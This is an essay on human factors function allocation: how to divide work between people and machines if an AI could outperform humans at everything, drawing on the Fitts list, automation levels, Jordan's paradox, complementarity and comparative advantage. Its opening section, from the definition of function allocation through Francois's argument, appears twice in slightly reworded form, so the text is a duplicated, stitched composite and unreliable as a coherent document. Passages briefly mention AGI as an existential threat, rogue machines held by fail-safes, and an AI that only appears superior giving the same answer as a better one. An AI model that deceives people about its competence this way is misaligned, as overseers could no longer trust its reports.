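# Which functions people should keep if an AI could do everything

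## What function allocation is and what the hypothetical assumes

Human factors, called ergonomics in many countries, is the study of people working with machines. One of its oldest questions is how to divide a job between the two, and the classic treatment of that question concerns air traffic control. In 1950 ten psychologists set out to advise the US Air Navigation Development Board on the research it would need when planning new equipment for guiding aircraft. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) began with what air traffic control has to achieve, then asked which parts of that work should go to human operators and which to machines.

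A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described by its purpose rather than by who or what does it. Functions can be hard to describe this way because it is easy to describe the current equipment and methods instead. Around a busy airport in 1951, for example, aircraft waited in stacks, circling one above another, and controllers usually moved them down one at a time. The function was to turn irregular arrivals into evenly spaced landings, and stacking was only one method of doing it. Changing the aircraft's speeds or the length of their paths would serve just as well. Describing the function as "space the landings" leaves open who or what does it, while "the controller brings the next aircraft down the stack" already assigns the work to a human.

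Function allocation is deciding which of a system's functions a human performs, which a machine performs, and which they share. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the usual procedure is to start from the system's goal, work backward to the conditions needed to reach it, and predict whether automation or a person would meet each condition more reliably and economically.

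Take two airliners on converging paths at the same height, eight minutes from meeting. Dealing with them involves at least six functions:

- sensing traffic, which means finding out where each aircraft is and how fast it is moving;
- predicting conflicts, here working out that these two will come too close;
- choosing a resolution, such as a turn for one of them or a change of height;
- issuing instructions to the pilots and making sure they have understood;
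- setting safety goals, that is, deciding how close is too close and how much delay is worth accepting to keep aircraft apart;
- answering for accidents, if the aircraft collide after all.

Fitts and colleagues describe controllers doing the first four. Controllers size up displays, exchange messages, make decisions and issue directions. The goals did not come from the controllers. The psychologists put safety first and full use of the runway second, but they were not certain of the second, and one of their proposed research questions was whether runway use is the best single measure of a control system's efficiency. The two goals can also conflict, since a detour that prevents a collision delays the flight.

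### Levels and stages

People and machines can share a function. Fitts and colleagues described four possible futures for the controller: no human operators, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic machinery with people performing certain critical functions, and human control with much better displays and computers. Later researchers wanted finer steps. The level of automation is how much of a function the machine does and decides, on a scale from none to acting without telling anyone. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) traces the first such scale to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Its ten levels are listed below, with the two airliners as the example.

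| Level | What the computer does | The two airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller works out a turn unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every turn, climb and speed change available |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the three best |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes a left turn for the second aircraft |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | It sends the turn when the controller accepts |
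| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the turn after twenty seconds unless the controller stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It sends the turn and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The controller has to ask why the aircraft turned |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The controller may never hear of the turn |
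| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The controller has no part in it |

Some steps are larger than others. If a distracted controller doesn't respond, the instruction is held at level 5 but goes out at level 6. From level 7 up, nobody can prevent the action in advance, and the levels differ mostly in what people find out.

A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. A radar system may gather positions with no human help while a person still makes every decision about them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had made a similar division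 but merged the first two stages. Under the 2000 model, a designer tries out a level for each stage, checks how it affects people's performance, then weighs reliability, safety and cost. The result is an upper and a lower limit on automation rather than one correct level.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains why researchers at the time considered automating a task only partly, even when the machine was good at it. Earlier designs assigned each task wholly to the human or wholly to the machine, and people who had handed a task over lost track of what was happening. Intermediate levels of automation were meant to keep them involved, so that the human and the machine together would perform better. This reason for partial automation is about results, and it depends on the human still having something to add.

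The four stages match the first four functions of the air traffic example almost exactly, but they leave out the other two. A control system could run at level 10 in every stage while a ministry still set its safety goals and a court still decided who must pay after a crash. So "fully automatic" in the engineer's sense means much less than "the machine does everything". Writers on meaningful human control ask whether anyone could properly answer for such a system. Meaningful human control exists when a system responds to human reasons and its actions trace back to people who understand it and can answer for it.

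### Four readings of "could do everything"

The hypothetical is that one AI system could perform every function better than any human. Such a system would be a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use a stricter definition, which requires general intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities. They assume it will arrive this century so that they can examine the consequences, and they don't argue that it will. The hypothetical is an assumption of the same kind. It removes the ordinary reasons for keeping people in a system so that we can see which reasons remain. For instance, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) holds that air traffic controllers' experience and judgement will remain necessary because no automation,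 and no designer of it, can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment. Under the hypothetical, the machine handles unforeseen events better than the controller does, so this reason no longer applies.

But the supposition can mean at least four things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

1. Task by task, the AI does better than the best human.
2. The AI does better at all the tasks at once, and cheaply.
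3. The AI is better at judging what should be done in the first place.
4. People know that all this is so.

Even if an AI system is better than people at every task, there may not be enough of it to do them all. If it can handle the air traffic approaching Chicago or run the hospitals of Illinois, but not both, people will have to do one of them, and they should probably take the job where they fall short by less. Economists call this comparative advantage. It means that people can be worse at everything and still have work, as long as the machine is scarce or expensive. Bostrom and colleagues remove this limit by assuming cheap, generally intelligent machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research. They explain in a footnote that they say "almost" because customers may want human labour for its own sake, as some do with handmade goods.

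Neither of these covers the choice of goals. "Better" needs a standard, and in air traffic control somebody has to supply it. If one automatic controller keeps aircraft further apart and another lands more of them per hour, which is better depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Skill at turning aircraft doesn't settle that. An AI could be unbeatable at the first four functions for any safety goal people gave it and still choose safety goals poorly. That it also chooses them better is a further assumption, and not everyone will grant that it makes sense, because it requires that there be better and worse answers for the machine to find.

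The claim that people know the AI to be better does not follow from the other three, because it concerns people's evidence and they concern the machine. It does depend on the AI being better, since nobody can know something false. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one flight in ten million ends in a collision under human controllers. If an AI had exactly the same collision rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* flights without a collision would be about e^(−*np*), which drops to 5 per cent when *np* reaches 3. The authorities would therefore need some thirty million flights without a collision before they could say, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the AI does better than people did, even if it had been better from the first day. It would be harder still to know this about safety goals, because there is no count of collisions to consult.

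Asking the AI whether it is better at everything gives evidence only to someone who already has grounds to think it competent and honest, and those grounds are what was missing. This is so even though an AI that was better at everything would also be better at assessing AI systems, because a system that is better and one that only appears better may give the same answer. Whoever allocates the functions has to act on what they have reason to believe, and for that purpose an AI whose superiority nobody can detect may look no different from a convincing failure.

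### Who has used the hypothetical, and on which reading

The supposition is fairly new in human factors. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) use "Prometheus", a fictional system invented by the physicist Max Tegmark, as a test case for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. They consider fifteen categories of human factors methods and conclude that all of them could help in designing such a system, though some would need extending. They ask how to manage the machine's risks rather than what to leave to people once it exists. They think that artificial general intelligence might destroy humanity, so their reading of the supposition cannot assume that the machine has good judgement about ends.

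A follow-up paper, *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023), collects the views of ten researchers, who broadly agree that the technology could pose an existential threat. It also finds little evidence that human factors is influencing the programmes that develop the technology. These opinions show that people in the field now take the supposition seriously enough to plan around it, though they do not measure the risk.

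Economists reach the same supposition when studying wages. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, discusses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which machines take over one sector after another, yet workers keep a fairly stable share of income. Automation pushes labour's share down because fewer sectors use workers. But consumers spend a growing part of their wealth on what machines cannot yet produce, which raises prices in those sectors and pushes labour's share back up. This balance lasts only while people do something better than machines. Francois asks what happens if people no longer do anything better and machines also do all the inventing.

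Francois thinks that a great deal of human work remains, and that it is political. Suppose that in 2035 a society instructs its machines to maximise human welfare, and that by 2050 most people have come to care about other mammals as much as about themselves. The machines are still pursuing the aims of 2035. They may or may not be violating the new ones, and he asks, "how will we know without checking?" Some people would have to find out what the machines are doing, others would have to explain it to the voters, and the voters would have to decide what to change. Francois assumes that fail-safes against rogue machines work, so he is not describing a rebellion.

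He concedes that the machines would make better decisions if they had a well-defined objective, but he denies that a society ever has one. He cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions together. I doubt that the theorem is enough to support his argument. It limits elections and parliaments just as it limits machines, so it gives no reason to prefer the human procedure.

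## What function allocation is and what the hypothetical assumes

Human factors, which Europeans often call ergonomics, is the study of people working with machines. One of its oldest questions is how to divide a job between the two. The classic treatment of this question concerned air traffic control. In 1950, ten psychologists set out to advise the US Air Navigation Development Board on the research it would need as it planned new equipment for guiding aircraft. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) began with what air traffic control has to achieve, then asked which parts of that work should go to human operators and which to machines.

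A function is a piece of work that a system must get done, described by its purpose and not by who or what does it. Describing work this way is hard because it is easy to mistake the equipment of the day for the problem. Around a busy airport in 1951, aircraft waited in stacks, circling one above another, and controllers usually moved them down one at a time. Stacking was a method, and its function was to turn aircraft that arrived at irregular intervals into an evenly spaced line of landings. Changing the aircraft's speeds or the length of their paths could serve the same purpose. The description "space the landings" leaves open who or what does the work, while "the controller brings the next aircraft down the stack" already names a person.

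Function allocation is deciding which of a system's functions a human performs, which a machine performs, and which they share. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes the usual procedure as starting from the system's goal, working backward to the conditions required to reach it, and then predicting whether automation or a person would meet each condition more reliably and economically.

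Take two airliners on converging paths at the same height, eight minutes from meeting. Dealing with them involves at least six functions:

- sensing traffic, which means finding out where each aircraft is and how fast it is moving;
- predicting conflicts, here working out that these two will come too close;
- choosing a resolution, such as a turn for one of them or a change of height;
- issuing instructions to the pilots and making sure they have understood;
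- setting safety goals, that is, deciding how close is too close and how much delay is worth accepting to keep aircraft apart;
- answering for accidents, if the aircraft collide after all.

Fitts and colleagues describe controllers as doing the first four: they size up displays, exchange messages, make decisions and issue directions. The goals came from elsewhere. The psychologists put safety first and full use of the runway second, but they were not certain of the second, and proposed studying whether runway use is the best single measure of a control system's efficiency. The two goals can also conflict, since a detour that prevents a collision delays the flight.

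### Levels and stages

People and machines can share a function. Fitts and colleagues sketched four possible futures for the controller: no human operators, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic machinery with people performing certain critical functions, and human control with much better displays and computers. Later researchers wanted finer steps. The level of automation is how much of a function the machine does and decides, on a scale from none to acting without telling anyone. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019) traces the first such scale to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their manipulators. The scale has ten levels, listed here with the two airliners as the example.

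| Level | What the computer does | The two airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller works out a turn unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every turn, climb and speed change available |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the three best |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes a left turn for the second aircraft |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | It sends the turn when the controller accepts |
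| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the turn after twenty seconds unless the controller stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It sends the turn and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The controller has to ask why the aircraft turned |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The controller may never hear of the turn |
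| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The controller has no part in it |

Some steps are larger than others. If a distracted controller doesn't respond, the instruction is held back at level 5 but goes out at level 6. From level 7 up, nobody can veto the action in advance, and the remaining levels differ mostly in what people find out.

A single number for a system's level of automation also hides differences between its functions. A radar system may gather positions with no human help while a person makes every decision about them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had made a similar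 division but combined the first two stages. Under the 2000 model, a designer tries out a level for each stage, checks how it affects the performance of the people involved, then weighs matters such as reliability, safety and cost, and ends with upper and lower limits on the level of automation.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains why researchers of the time favored automating a task only partly, even with a good machine. Earlier designs assigned each task wholly to the human or wholly to the machine, and people who had handed a task over tended to lose track of what was happening. Researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people involved, so that the human and the machine together would perform better. This reason for partial automation concerns results, and it depends on the human still having something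 to add.

The four stages match the first four functions of the air traffic example almost exactly, but they don't cover the other two. A control system could run at level 10 in every stage while a ministry still set its safety goals and a court still decided who must pay after a crash. So "fully automatic" in the engineer's sense means considerably less than "the machine does everything". Writers on meaningful human control are concerned with whether anyone could properly answer for such a system. A system is under meaningful human control when it responds to human reasons and its actions trace back to people who understand it and can answer for it.

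### Four readings of "could do everything"

The hypothetical is that one AI system could perform every function better than any human. Such a system would be a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) uses a stricter definition, general intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities. The paper assumes that superintelligence will arrive this century in order to examine the consequences, and does not argue that it will.

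The hypothetical is useful because it removes the ordinary reasons for keeping people in a system and shows which reasons remain. For instance, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) holds that air traffic controllers' experience and judgement will remain necessary because neither automation nor its designers can foresee everything that may happen in a complex environment. Under the hypothetical, the machine handles unforeseen events better than the controller does, so this reason no longer applies.

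But the supposition can mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

1. Task by task, the AI does better than the best human.
2. The AI does better at all the tasks at once, and cheaply.
3. The AI is better at judging what should be done in the first place.
4. People know that all this is so.

An AI that is better than people at every task may still lack the capacity to do them all. If the system can run the approaches to Chicago or the hospitals of Illinois, but not both, people will have to do one of them, and they should probably take the job where they fall short by less. Economists call this comparative advantage. It gives people work even if they are worse at everything, as long as the machine is scarce or expensive. Bostrom and colleagues remove this limit by assuming cheap, generally intelligent machines that could substitute for almost all human labour,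 including scientific research. They say "almost" because customers may want human labour for its own sake, as some do with handmade goods, an exception they note in a footnote.

Neither of these covers the choice of goals. Calling one air traffic controller better than another requires a standard, which somebody has to supply. Suppose one automatic controller keeps aircraft further apart while another lands more of them per hour. Which is better depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and neither machine's skill at turning aircraft settles that. An AI could be unbeatable at the first four functions for any safety goal people gave it and still choose safety goals poorly. That it also chooses goals better than people do is a further assumption, and not everyone will accept that it makes sense, because it implies that there are better and worse answers to find.

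The claim that people know the AI to be better does not follow from the other three, because it concerns people's evidence and they concern the machine. It does depend on them, since nobody can know something that is false. An AI could be better from its first day, and people might not know it for a long time. Suppose, with invented figures, that one flight in ten million ends in a collision under human controllers. If an AI had exactly the same rate *p*, its chance of getting through *n* flights without a collision would be about e^(−*np*), which drops to 5 per cent when *np* reaches 3. The authorities would therefore need about thirty million flights without a collision before they could say, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the AI does better than people did. Getting evidence is harder for safety goals, because there is no count of collisions to consult.

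People can't confirm that an AI is better at everything just by asking it, even though such an AI would also be better at assessing AI systems. Its answer counts as evidence only for someone who already has grounds to think it competent and honest, and those grounds are what is missing. A system that only appears better may give the same answer. Whoever allocates the functions has to act on what they have reason to believe, so for that purpose an AI whose superiority nobody can confirm may look no different from one that only appears superior.

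### Who has used the hypothetical, and on which reading

The supposition that an AI could do everything is fairly new in human factors. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) use "Prometheus", a fictional system created by the physicist Max Tegmark, as a test case for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. They identify fifteen categories of human factors method and conclude that all of them could contribute to designing such a system, though some would need extending. They ask how to manage the machine's risks rather than what to leave to people once it exists. They think that artificial general intelligence might destroy humanity, so they cannot be assuming that it would have good judgement about ends.

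A follow-up paper, *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023), collects the views of ten researchers, who broadly agree that the technology could pose an existential threat. It also finds little evidence that human factors is influencing the programmes that develop it. Ten opinions can't measure the risk, but they show that some people in the field now take the supposition seriously enough to plan around it.

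Economists reach the same assumption by studying wages. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, discusses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which machines take over one sector after another, yet workers keep a fairly stable share of income. Their share falls as fewer sectors use labour, but consumers spend more and more of their wealth on what machines cannot yet produce, which raises prices in those sectors and pushes the share back up. This balance lasts only while people do something better than machines. Francois asks what happens in the limiting case where people do nothing better and machines also do all the inventing.

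Francois thinks that a great deal of human work would remain, and that it would be political. Suppose that in 2035 a society instructs its machines to maximise human welfare, and that by 2050 most people have come to care about other mammals as much as about themselves. The machines, still pursuing the aims of 2035, may or may not be violating the new ones, and Francois asks, "how will we know without checking?" Some people would have to find out what the machines are doing, others would have to explain it to the voters, and the voters would have to decide what to change. He assumes that fail-safes against rogue machines work, so his concern is not rebellion.

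He concedes that the machines would make better decisions given a well-defined objective, but he denies that a society ever has one. He cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem probably doesn't support his case, because it limits elections and parliaments just as it limits machines and so gives no reason to prefer the human procedure. His other argument is stronger. He says that when the question is what a society wants, human decision-making is irreplaceable "almost by definition". That is a claim about whose decision it is, so a more capable machine would not refute it.

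As of October 2026, no AI system fits the hypothetical on any of the four readings. The best models now outdo specialists at a growing number of well-defined intellectual tasks, but their abilities are uneven, and people still set their aims and have to catch their mistakes. In their 1951 comparison of people and machines, Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that reasons inductively, which is now plainly out of date. Their caution that nobody can foresee what machines people will build has held up better.

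## The rule that each function goes to the better performer

Under the better-performer rule, each function should go to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. A radar that finds distant aircraft more reliably than a lookout with binoculars gets the job of sensing traffic, while a controller who calms frightened pilots better than a recorded message does keeps that job. Fitts and colleagues observed in 1951 that anyone who decides to build a machine for some operation has usually already decided that a machine can do it better, faster or more reliably than a person. They added that engineers had few principles for making that earlier decision, and they tried to supply some.

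If an AI could do everything, the rule would leave people with nothing to do. So it matters whether there are good grounds for the rule, and whether the people credited with it ever proposed it.

### The Fitts list

The psychologists wrote eleven short statements, six about what humans did better and five about what machines did better. Later writers call these the Fitts list, after the report's editor. The illustrations in the right-hand column come from the same chapter.

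| Function | Better performer in 1951 | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Human | Seeing a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
| Perceiving patterns | Human | Recognising one's own car in any light, from any angle, under any amount of dust |
| Improvising | Human | Trying many different solutions to the same problem |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Human | Drawing on an experience from long ago when it suddenly matters |
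| Reasoning inductively | Human | Having the original idea behind Einstein's theory |
| Exercising judgement | Human | Handling an emergency that isn't quite like any earlier one |
| Responding quickly and applying force smoothly | Machine | Disoriented pilots took about a second and a half to begin levelling the aircraft |
| Doing repetitive, routine work | Machine | Machines make fewer errors and don't get bored |
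| Storing something briefly, then erasing it completely | Machine | Controllers have to ask pilots to confirm that they took in a critical fact |
| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machine | Working through every deduction from postulates that people have supplied |
| Doing many things at once | Machine | A person thinking hard can attend to only one problem at a time |

The authors qualified the list heavily. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and admitted that some of their claims about human abilities were little better than informed opinion. They wanted much more specific information before anyone decided how best to divide the work between people and machines. They also warned that people could get bored monitoring machines and could lose their skills.

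They set cost aside, but their passing remark about it conflicts with the rule. They thought that for any fixed amount of money, one combination of human and machine elements is probably the most efficient. A designer seeking that combination may well leave some function with a slower human and spend the money elsewhere. The usual procedure that HFES describes also weighs both economy and reliability. HFES adds that people usually perform their assigned functions best with machine help, for instance in sensing and displaying information.

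The ten psychologists never stated the rule without qualifications. Later readers got it by taking the list literally, and by the 1980s many of them knew it as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". When Older and colleagues reviewed allocation methods in 1997, the list and its variants were still the technique practitioners used most. Fitts himself had turned against the list by 1962, when he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading.

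To find out how dated the eleven statements had become, de Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering master's students and 2,948 crowdsourced respondents from 103 countries whether humans or machines were better at each function. Respondents now favoured machines for detection, perception and long-term memory, which the 1951 list had given to humans. Improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement did not switch.

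The survey collected opinions and did not test people against machines. Respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. When asked about memory, for example, one might picture a search engine and another a filing cabinet. The survey also predates the AI systems that now write, program and hold conversations. Even so, respondents thought that, within a lifetime, people had lost their advantage in half of the functions the 1951 report had listed as human strengths. De Winter and Hancock point out that the report had anticipated some of the disagreements. For example, it noted that instruments can respond to wavelengths that human eyes and ears cannot.

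### Describing automation and recommending it

The best-known defence of the list is *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, by de Winter and Dodou (2014). They treat the list as a scientific theory meant to explain and predict the allocations that designers actually make. They judge it by six criteria from cognitive science, including simplicity, plausibility and fit with the data, and conclude that it does well on all six.

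De Winter and Dodou cite as evidence how designers have automated aviation, robotics and driving. Computers mostly collect data and run automatic controls, while operators work out the system's state, diagnose faults and plan. Designers have automated routine tasks sooner than unpredictable ones. De Winter and Dodou grant that the list omits a great deal, including job satisfaction, social values and tasks that people and machines do equally well. But they argue that more elaborate models tend to apply only to narrow cases, and that nobody should expect one theory to cover everything.

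The rule plausibly describes how functions are divided between people and machines, provided that "better" includes "cheaper". A robot could probably trim trees, for instance, but so far hardly anyone has found it worth the cost of developing one. However, if "better" covers whatever tips the decision, no observation could refute the rule, because any function that stays with people would count as one the machine does not yet do better.

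A larger problem arises when someone treats the description as advice. De Winter and Dodou say the theory is not meant to guide engineering decisions. Yet when they state the regularity, they write that if the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated". Their evidence does not support the word "must". An economist, for example, can accurately report that firms tend to move factories to places with low wages without recommending that they do so.

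Even if designers have usually given each function to the better performer, concluding that they should takes a further premise, perhaps that designers have mostly allocated functions well. That could be true, since few people want lift operators back. But designers also automate because their competitors do, and a habit that spreads for that reason may be good or bad. The history of automation can at most make it likely that functions will go to the better performer.

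### Jordan's paradox

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct and objected to the comparison itself. His argument is easiest to follow with one step filled in from Fitts's article of the year before:

1. To compare a person with a machine at some function, a designer needs terms that apply to both, such as speed, error rate, force or the amount of information stored.
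2. These are the terms in which engineers describe machines, so a full account of the person's work in those terms amounts to a specification for a machine.
3. Engineers who have the specification can build the machine and improve it until it outperforms the person. Fitts supplied the reason: if we understand how someone performs a function, we have a mathematical model of it, and the model should let us build a device that does the same thing or does it better.
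4. By the better-performer rule, the function then goes to the machine.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other function, so designers who follow the rule end up removing people from the system altogether.

Under this rule, people keep only the functions that nobody has yet managed to describe. Fitts accepted this, writing that failure to build a machine that matches a person at some function just shows how little we know about psychology. James Reason, who studied human error, restated the paradox in 1987. A machine should perform any task that designers can describe exactly, and for the rest they have to rely on the ill-defined flexibility of a human being.

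Step 3 is the weakest, because knowing how well a person does something is different from knowing how the person does it. Anyone in 1951 could have written the specification "recognise this car in any light", but for decades afterwards nobody could build a machine that met it. Engineers no longer always need to know how a person does a task, because machine-learning systems can learn it from examples, and often nobody can explain in detail how those systems work. Reason's version doesn't account for the many tasks that machines now perform even though people can't describe them exactly. Jordan's conclusion has therefore become more plausible, even though one of his steps doesn't hold in general.

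De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious. They reply that the list explicitly includes human abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms, such as inductive reasoning. They also point to the report's foreword, which includes a reviewer's warning against relying exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour. This answers the charge that Fitts and colleagues thought of people as machines, but it is a much weaker defence of the rule, because the inability of machines to reason inductively in 1951 gave no reason to think that none ever would.

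If an AI could do everything, the reply fails completely because the human column is empty. The rule then assigns every function to the AI, even without Jordan's first three steps.

Jordan evidently thought this counted against the rule, but removing people from a system is absurd only if there was some reason to have them in it. If the only aim is to land aircraft safely, and a system without people does that better, its designers have succeeded. Anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable must think people belong in the system for some reason besides how well they perform, and a comparison of abilities can't supply that reason.

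### Complementarity and the attack on substitution

Jordan proposed asking how people and machines could each make up for what the other lacks, instead of treating them as rivals. He thought people were flexible but inconsistent, and machines were consistent but not flexible at all. Human factors researchers call this approach complementarity, and many prefer it to the Fitts list.

In *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) presented an "un-Fitts list". They objected that the original Fitts list dwells on human shortcomings and encourages designers to compensate for them. On their account, a machine is limited by its ontology, the set of categories it uses to sort the world. It is therefore bad at noticing that circumstances have changed and unaware that its model of the world is itself part of the world. It needs people to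 keep it suited to its context and to repair its categories. People build machines to stay informed, correct their perceptions and act on changing situations.

A hospital computer might sort patients into "admitted" and "discharged". When the hospital starts treating some patients at home, somebody has to notice that they fit neither category and add a new one. The un-Fitts list describes this dependence on people well, but its claims about machines can go out of date, as those in the 1951 Fitts list did. Each need that Hoffman and colleagues list is a performance reason for keeping a function human, meaning a reason that lapses once the machine performs the function well enough. The hospital would no longer need people for this task if an AI spotted the home patients before the staff did and revised its own categories.

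Complementarity has a more durable form, because a weaker performer can still improve a team. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI misses 2 of every 100 tumours on a set of scans and a radiologist misses 10. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only about 2 tumours in every 1,000 (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002). A second copy of the AI would probably miss the same tumours as the first. The radiologist is then the more useful second reader, even though she is less accurate, but a designer who applied the better-performer rule to "reading scans" would exclude her.

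A defender of the rule can repair it by counting "catching what the first reading missed" as a separate function. Under the hypothetical, the AI does that better too, so the rule leaves the radiologist no role. But designers then can't allocate functions from a list of separate abilities, because they have to compare whole arrangements of readers.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and urged designers to stop asking "who does what". They criticized what Nadine Sarter and colleagues had named the substitution myth, the belief that designers can replace a person with a machine in one function and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Dekker and Woods denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses that can be listed, because a new machine changes the work around it and what people are good and bad at. They preferred to ask how to make automated systems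 good team players.

The 1951 report itself contains a small example of the kind of side effect that Dekker and Woods say automation has on work in general, though the cause was a new board for tracking flights, not automation. Most air traffic centres had installed the boards in a way that kept the controller's assistant from seeing what the controller was doing. The assistants could no longer learn much on the job, and Fitts and colleagues thought the aviation authority might soon have to open special schools.

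Gavan Lintern answered that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. This seems right, because whoever designs a control room has to decide whether the computer or the controller sends the instruction, and the advice to "make it a team player" doesn't settle that. De Winter and Dodou similarly complain that theories of complementarity don't specify what to automate, which makes them hard to test. But Lintern's point doesn't answer most of the criticism, because designers can keep allocating functions while admitting that each allocation changes the abilities they were comparing.

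The criticism of substitution applies less under the hypothetical. Once the AI does everything, nobody is left in the work whose strengths and weaknesses could shift, and any new function that automation creates also goes to the AI. The criticism still matters when judging evidence. If an AI has outperformed people at each function separately, in tests within a system that people were running, those tests don't establish how it would do with all the functions at once and the people gone.

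### Why a worse performer may still have work

The rule can also waste capacity, even when the AI really is better at everything. Suppose a clinic has one AI system and one human employee. In an hour, the AI can make 100 diagnoses or write 50 letters to patients. The employee can make 2 diagnoses or write 4 letters. The AI is better at both, so under the rule it does both and the employee does neither.

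Suppose the clinic needs 4 letters this hour and as many diagnoses as possible. At 50 letters an hour, the AI would spend 4.8 minutes on the letters, enough time to make 8 diagnoses.

| Who does what | Letters | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does everything and the person does nothing | 4 | 92 |
| The AI writes the letters and then diagnoses, while the person diagnoses | 4 | 94 |
| The person writes the letters and the AI diagnoses | 4 | 100 |

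The person should write the letters. The clinic gives up two diagnoses for each letter the AI writes, but only half a diagnosis for each letter the person writes. The AI is 50 times as good as the person at diagnosis but only 12.5 times as good at letters, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters.

All of this assumes that the clinic can't get more AI capacity. If it can rent as much as it likes at a price *c* per hour, the person's hour of letters, which saves 0.08 hours of AI time, is worth 0.08*c*. Employing the person for the letters then pays only if 0.08*c* is more than *w*, the hourly cost of the person's food, housing and other upkeep. An hour of AI capacity must therefore cost more than 12.5 times an hour of upkeep, or more than $62.50 if upkeep is $5. If people can copy that capacity for less than a person's upkeep, the person's hour earns under 8 per cent of that upkeep.

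At that point the person still has a comparative advantage in letters, because the ratios haven't changed, but there is no longer any assurance that the advantage is worth a living wage. Farmers stopped keeping most of their horses after the tractor arrived, even though horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something.

A decent society would arguably feed people anyway, in which case their upkeep isn't really a cost of the letters, and the person's hour saves the clinic 4.8 minutes of AI time. This saving is small, and it disappears if the AI has to spend five minutes correcting the four letters.

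### The dispute over whether humans are still necessary

Human factors researchers disagree about how far machines will take over. In a 2023 article in *Ergonomics*, Peter Hancock asked whether humans are still necessary and answered, roughly, that they soon won't be needed to get work done. He points to mines without miners, dairy farms without farmers and aircraft without pilots. He argues that people first give up moment-to-moment control and become supervisors, and that the natural next step is for the supervisors to go too.

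He expects the remaining gap to close because robots are improving and designers are rebuilding workplaces to suit them, until some workplaces may not allow a human contribution at all. He thinks people can't keep up by practising, since he estimates that practice improves performance roughly threefold at best. He regards the Fitts list as an early case of people clinging to the illogical belief that they are necessary.

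Hancock wrote the article as a provocation and remarks that balanced treatments make no impact, so his confidence should probably carry less weight. He predicts that functions will go to whatever performs them most cheaply, and he calls it highly debatable whether this will be good for people in the long run. Like de Winter and Dodou, he describes the rule in use but gives no reason to follow it.

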